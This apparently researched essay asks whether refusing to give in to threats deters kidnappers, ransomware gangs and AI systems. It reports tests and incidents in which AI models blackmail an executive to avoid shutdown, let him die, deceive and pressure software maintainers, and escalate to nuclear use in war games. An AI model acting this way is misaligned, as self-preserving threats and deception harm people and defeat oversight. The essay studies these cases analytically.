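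Concern about later attacks gives a company little reason to refuse a ransom, because it suffers all the harm from its own locked systems while most of the benefit from discouraging gangs goes to other companies. Governments have more reason to consider the effect on later attacks, because they are responsible for all the likely victims.

The effect of police action is no clearer for ransomware than for kidnapping. Researchers at Nord Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), think operations against LockBit and other gangs helped reduce attacks in 2025. But the security firm ZeroFox counted a record number that year. LockBit has declined, but some of the criminals who worked with it seem to have moved to its rivals. Breaking up a kidnapping group may achieve more, because its members can't switch groups as easily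 as ransomware criminals, who can work remotely.

### Bans on paying

A ban on ransom payments makes organisations refuse even when paying would be better for them. North Carolina passed a ban in 2021, and in 2022 Florida forbade its state agencies, counties and municipalities to pay. There seems to be no reliable estimate of whether either law reduced attacks, and one would be difficult to make because each state's public bodies suffer few attacks and don't always report them. If a ban cut a state's usual total from 20 attacks a year to 15, the effect would be hard to detect for several years, because chance alone often changes such a total by four or five from one year to the next.

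Public bodies seem to be attractive targets for gangs that want money. In Sophos's international survey, 72% of state and local government organisations paid, more than in any other sector. If public bodies obeyed a ban on paying, gangs would lose much of their income from attacking them. Whether gangs would then stop attacking them depends on how carefully gangs choose their targets.

Britain is closer to banning ransomware payments than it was in 2025, but it hasn't yet done so. On 3 December 2026, the government said in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) that it would include the ban in its National Security Bill. According to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*, organisations that break the ban could face fines or other sanctions, and medium and large businesses would have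 to report an attack within 72 hours.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government has given no timetable for the ban. The government's announcement also didn't mention the 2025 proposal to make other businesses notify the authorities before paying. The ban's effect can't be measured yet because it hasn't begun, but 60% of respondents to the government's consultation expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covered (Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*).

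Some specialists doubt that a British ban on ransom payments would deter many attacks. RUSI, a London defence think tank, brought together 38 people from industry and government in early 2025. Some of them argued that most attackers are opportunists who don't single out Britain, and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world's total (Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026)). A ban covering only some of those victims would have little effect on a gang that attacks any network it can enter. As with kidnappers who don't choose victims by nationality, one country's refusal would slightly discourage attacks everywhere but do little to protect its own organisations.

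Refusing to pay a ransomware demand can also lead to deaths. A 2024 attack on Synnovis disrupted the blood tests it carries out for London hospitals. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* reports that the authorities linked one patient's death to a delayed result and that dozens of other patients were harmed. The case shows that an attack can harm people who may have no part in deciding whether to pay. However, paying might not have restored the service in time, so the death doesn't show how much harm a ban on payments would cause.

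### When threats are rare

These studies estimate D when H is a few lives or weeks of disruption. They rely on data from hundreds of kidnappings and thousands of computer attacks by groups that could see what others had earned and try again. There is no similar record of threats to kill millions of people, so the data can't directly show how many such threats a refusal would prevent.

Even if the same percentages applied to catastrophic threats, refusal would take much longer to prevent enough of them to be worthwhile. In the earlier example with p = 0.5 and r = 0.1, refusing a threat was worthwhile only if it prevented at least four others of the same size. Suppose a country faces ten kidnappings a year and one concession would permanently raise that number by 87%. Refusing would then prevent four kidnappings in less than six months. If the country faced one catastrophic threat a century,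 preventing four would take more than 400 years.

The percentages might be higher for catastrophic threats, because a threatener could use the same weapon repeatedly. They might also be lower, because one threatener's success wouldn't give anyone else such a weapon. Punishment would also help less, because a government can arrest a kidnapper after his first crime but has to stop someone who can kill millions before he acts.

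## Whether refusal would deter an AI system

Kidnappers and ransomware gangs mostly want money or the release of prisoners. They can go to prison, and they can see what others like them have earned. Refusal deters them, when it does, because of facts like these. An AI system that threatened a catastrophe might differ in all these respects, but not every difference would make refusal less effective.

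### Threats that AI systems have made

*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the best-known evidence that AI systems might threaten people, a set of tests published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers gave each of 16 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, a job handling email at an imaginary company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and that he planned to shut the model down and replace it that afternoon. Five leading models from five companies blackmailed Kyle in 79% to 96% of runs. When the researchers removed the threat of replacement, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

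In a harsher scenario, Kyle was stuck in a server room that was running out of oxygen. The models could cancel the automatic call for help, and on average they did so about 60% of the time.

The researchers had deliberately left the models few options. Some of the emails showed colleagues trying and failing to change Kyle's mind, and without those emails many models would probably have tried persuasion first. Models also misbehaved less often when they suspected a test. The results therefore show that these models could choose blackmail without being told to, but not how often they would do it in a real office. We also can't tell whether refusal would have deterred them, because Salib describes no version in which the model knew that Kyle or his company never gave in to blackmail.

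Newer Claude models blackmail less often in tests. According to NDTV's *Why Did Claude AI Try To Blackmail An Executive?*, Anthropic says that retraining lowered the blackmail rate from about 96% for Claude Opus 4 to around 3%, and that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in testing. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic was testing its own models, and a newer model might recognise such a famous scenario. In a follow-up study of other simulated workplaces, Anthropic found AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) altering records, hiding a change to some code and mislabelling a transcript, all of which are concealment rather than threats. An AI system that can achieve its goal secretly has no need to threaten anyone, and a policy of refusing threats gives it another reason to act secretly.

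AI agents have also acted against real people. In August 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that this had happened during one of its cybersecurity evaluations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and pressured its maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused (Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026)). Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* adds that the agent had invented several online identities and considered adopting another after someone exposed it. By these accounts, the agent relied on deception and made no threat. The refusal kept the code out of the project, but it doesn't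 seem to have made the agent stop trying.

An earlier case was closer to revenge. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, rejected an AI agent's proposed change. The agent then researched his past work and published an article attacking his character. It had not warned him beforehand, so the article could not have influenced his decision. Shambaugh thinks it unlikely that a person directly ordered the attack.

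There is also one unconfirmed report of real blackmail. Inc. Russia, citing the American news site TechCrunch, repeats an account by Barmak Meftah of the investment firm Ballistic Ventures. He said that when an employee tried to stop an AI agent from doing something, the agent searched the employee's mailbox, found compromising emails and threatened to send them to the board. Meftah has an interest in the story because his firm has invested in a company that sells protection against such behaviour.

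None of these incidents involved a threat of mass harm, and only Meftah's story involves a threat at all. An AI system could have made such a threat without the public knowing, since a government that received one might keep it secret. But language models have threatened mass death in simulations.

### Whether it would expect a refusal

Refusal can deter only a threatener who expects it. Some kidnappers don't know that a government refuses to pay ransoms. A language model is more likely to know, because it has learned from far more history and news than any kidnapper has read. This favours refusing, because a threatener who predicts refusals well will mostly leave refusers alone. But when the threatened harm is very large, even a few wrong predictions could be too many.

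However, accurate prediction helps only those who really would refuse, because a good predictor would also recognise a bluff. If a government says it will never concede but would give in to save a million people, the system may infer this from governments' past behaviour, including Israel's prisoner exchanges and the American arms sales to Iran.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some idea of how well language models predict an opponent. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next move and announced its own. It then privately chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

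Payne scored the options on a scale up to 1,000. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But the models sometimes made their worst mistakes when the stakes were highest. In one game, Gemini concluded from GPT-5.2's record of empty threats that it would use only conventional weapons, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack. If an AI system misjudged a government in this way and threatened it, expecting it to yield, both sides could suffer the disaster that the policy of refusal was meant to prevent.

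An AI system might also be easier to predict than a kidnapper. If its developer still has a copy, researchers could put the copy in the same situation many times, refuse its demand in half the runs and concede in the other half. The results would give them rough estimates of p and r, which no government has ever had for a human threatener.

However, the copy may behave differently if it suspects a test, as some models did in Anthropic's experiment. A system may also mistake a real situation for a test. AISI still doesn't know when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Help Net Security describes a separate incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 worked out during an evaluation that it was on the live internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A system that reasoned like this might carry out a real threat because it thought nobody could get hurt.

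### What it would gain or lose

Refusal does little to deter hostage-takers who want publicity or martyrdom, but an AI system might want only the concession. Models in Anthropic's tests used blackmail when it could prevent their replacement but not when there was nothing to prevent. A system that makes threats only as a means to an end has no reason to make one it expects to fail, which favours refusing.

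The server room scenario is a counterexample. The model made no demand there, because Kyle's death would stop the replacement. Refusal doesn't remove a system's motive for harm that directly serves its purpose. A concession might, because the model would have had no reason to let Kyle die if he had cancelled the replacement. Against a system like this, p could be high and r low, in which case conceding would be better unless the system demanded something as bad as the harm.

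Payne's results seem at first to show that refusal doesn't deter language models. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Yet the threats continued. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The opponent reduced its own level of violence after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks for which Payne could observe the response.

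But players could also win territory by force, so they had reasons to attack an opponent who would never concede. Payne didn't test a policy of refusal that both sides knew about in advance. He also told the models to act as leaders with particular temperaments, and in some scenarios he warned them that the opportunity might not come again. The models may have been acting out the kind of war game these prompts suggested.

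Brinkmanship restrains a threatener only if they would also suffer the harm. An AI system that could keep running without people might not, which is a reason to concede. But computers need electricity, repairs and new parts, and people still provide most of these, so a system that killed those people would soon stop working. This protection would weaken as machines took over the work, and it wouldn't apply to a system that didn't care whether it survived.

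A system that faces shutdown anyway may have nothing to lose. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never beat another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its games. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, the results suggest that refusing a system's demand while announcing when it will be switched off could be particularly dangerous. If people can switch it off immediately, it would be safer to do that before refusing.

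Even then, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war. It reached all-out war twice because the simulation occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one to represent accidents. Gemini deliberately chose it once. A target who refuses therefore can't rely on the system's reluctance to start all-out war, since an accident may still cause one.

### Whether anyone could punish it

The record of kidnapping suggests that prison may deter people more than refusal does. Nobody can imprison an AI system. People can delete or retrain it, but that punishes the system only if it cares about its survival or its goals. In Kyle's case, the model expected deletion anyway, so a threat to delete it for blackmail would have given it no further reason to refrain. There may also be other copies with the same goals, and deleting one might not matter much to the rest.

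If an AI system isn't punished for a failed threat, it loses little by making one, so it may make threats even when the chance of a concession is small. Refusal then deters it less than it deters kidnappers, which strengthens the case for conceding once a threat has been made.

Defenders of refusal can reply that people have powers over an AI system that police don't have over criminals. As long as its operators control the hardware, they can stop the system before it acts and change its goals. Salib argues that the law should also give AI systems incentives directly, for instance by imposing legal duties on them or granting them powers, as it does with corporations. A system that could own property or make contracts would have something to lose if it broke the law. This might deter a system that expected to go on trading with people for years, but it would hardly deter one that expected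 to be more powerful than the courts.

### Whether it could make a believable promise

A stronger threatener has less reason to keep its word. This commitment problem is the strongest reason to refuse demands that would make an AI system more powerful, and Payne's games suggest that it isn't only theoretical.

On average, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when it stayed at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels, in 60% to 70% of its moves, it was more violent than it had announced. Its opponents could see this pattern but failed to adjust to it. In the survey by Cebul and colleagues, people were more confident that a threatener would show restraint if it had kept an earlier agreement. If a system behaved as Claude did in these games, a long record of keeping small promises would be poor evidence that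 it would keep a large one.

The contrary view is that an AI system might eventually be able to prove its intentions. Unlike a kidnapper, it could let people inspect its code, or alter itself so that it couldn't break its word. If this worked, r could be lower than any human threatener could make it, and conceding would become much safer. But the system could use the same method to prove that it would carry out its threat. People would also need to understand what they were inspecting. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, but Salib notes that it is uncertain how far this reasoning reflects what drives their behaviour.

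The system also has to believe people. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 read an assurance from Kyle that its replacement would have the same priorities. In its written reasoning, it objected that this "cannot be verified" and concluded that it had to preserve itself. If people conceded by promising never to shut a system down, it might doubt them for the same reason. It could then keep its weapon, or even use it, because it expected them to break their promise. That would raise r even if the system was sincere when it made its own promise.

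### What later systems would learn

AI systems could learn from a successful threat more directly than kidnappers, who may hear about each other's ransoms. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If a system gets what it wants by threatening someone, and is rewarded for getting it, training will make the next version more likely to threaten people. This increases D and favours refusing.

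In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) show how quickly a model can learn to break rules when training rewards it for doing so, although they didn't train it to make threats. They rewarded a model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Within 60 training steps, the share of these requests that it answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82%. Other versions of the model had first learned a set of written rules, which in most cases included one against causing harm. They reached 60% after 60 steps and had nearly caught up with the first model after 120. Before most of their harmful answers, they reasoned that their rules didn't apply. A model that has learned not to threaten people might similarly produce reasoning that excuses threats if training rewarded them.

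Many copies of an AI system could also learn from a single concession that threats work. In the earlier example, refusing a threat against a million people was worthwhile only if it prevented at least four more like it. If a concession affected only ten systems that could each make such a threat once, it would have to raise each system's chance of doing so by 40 percentage points to lead to four more threats on average. With 1,000 systems, a rise of 0.4 points would be enough. However, if 1,000 systems could each kill a million people, that capability would be a much larger problem than the policy on concessions.

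There are two good replies to the reinforcement argument. One is that developers choose what to reward. Even after someone has conceded to a threat, developers can leave the episode out of the training data or penalise it, whereas a government can't make kidnappers forget that kidnapping earned them a ransom.

The other reply is that models may learn to make threats even if none of their threats has ever succeeded. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers whether misaligned rewards encouraged the blackmail in the company's tests, and concludes that most of it came from the model's initial training on large amounts of text and that later training failed to discourage it. NDTV reports that Anthropic blames stories and online discussions in which AI systems are manipulative or desperate to stay switched on. If so, refusing Kyle's blackmailer would have done little to prevent further blackmail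 compared with better training.

However, developers don't control everything that systems learn from. Other companies could train their models on text that includes news of a successful threat. During AISI's tests, one agent left instructions and account details in public, and agents in later runs found and used them without any new training. An agent whose threat had succeeded could leave instructions in the same way.

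This matters only if there are more threats to come. A kidnapper who spends his ransom has to kidnap someone else to get another, but a system that won permanent control would never need to make a second threat. What later systems learned from its success would hardly matter. People could still refuse because of what they would lose by giving up control (c), but not to discourage later threats. The reinforcement argument is therefore strongest when a system demands something like money or computing time, because it would probably want more and people could still refuse its next demand.

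### Diverting threats to a harmless target

If an AI system might make its threat regardless of the target's policy, making refusal less dangerous would help. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests one way to do this when an AI agent negotiates on someone's behalf. The person gives the agent an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, so that others can threaten something harmless instead.

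In their example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob can make his agent care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 of its own money as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out this threat would cost the rival the same, and the threat is equally likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

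Suppose Bob's agent receives 100 threats and gives in to 60 of them, and the threateners carry out half of the other 40. Without a surrogate goal, Bob suffers 20 attacks. If he has one and all the threateners switch to the harmless threat, he suffers none, but he still makes 60 concessions. The surrogate goal reduces the harm from refusing, but it doesn't discourage threats or reduce what Bob loses by conceding.

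Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same. They wanted a model to give in to both equally often. Simply instructing it to do this worked badly. Training it on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. The model first decides whether someone is threatening to burn money. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

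Training on examples matched the responses to ordinary threats most closely, and the three-step procedure was nearly as close. The procedure interfered less with the agent's other behaviour. When money might burn for reasons unrelated to any threat, the procedure changed the agent's choices by 1% to 5%, while training changed them by about 9%.

These experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and don't show how often an AI agent would naturally concede. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, and others gave in even to pointless ones. Oesterheld and colleagues changed the models' instructions to produce more varied and sensible responses. The models were always the targets, so it is unclear whether an AI system making a threat would accept the harmless substitute. It would have to trust that the other agent cared about the substitute, and it would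 have no reason to switch if the harm itself were its goal, as it was for the models in the server room.

Surrogate goals would be harder to use against a catastrophic threat. Ministers can't make themselves mind a pile of burning money as much as a million deaths, so they would have to let an AI agent decide for them and convince the threatener that they wouldn't overrule it. They would also have to accept that the agent might give up something valuable to prevent a harmless fire. If the threatener demanded permanent control, the agent would be as likely to hand it over as it would be without the surrogate goal.
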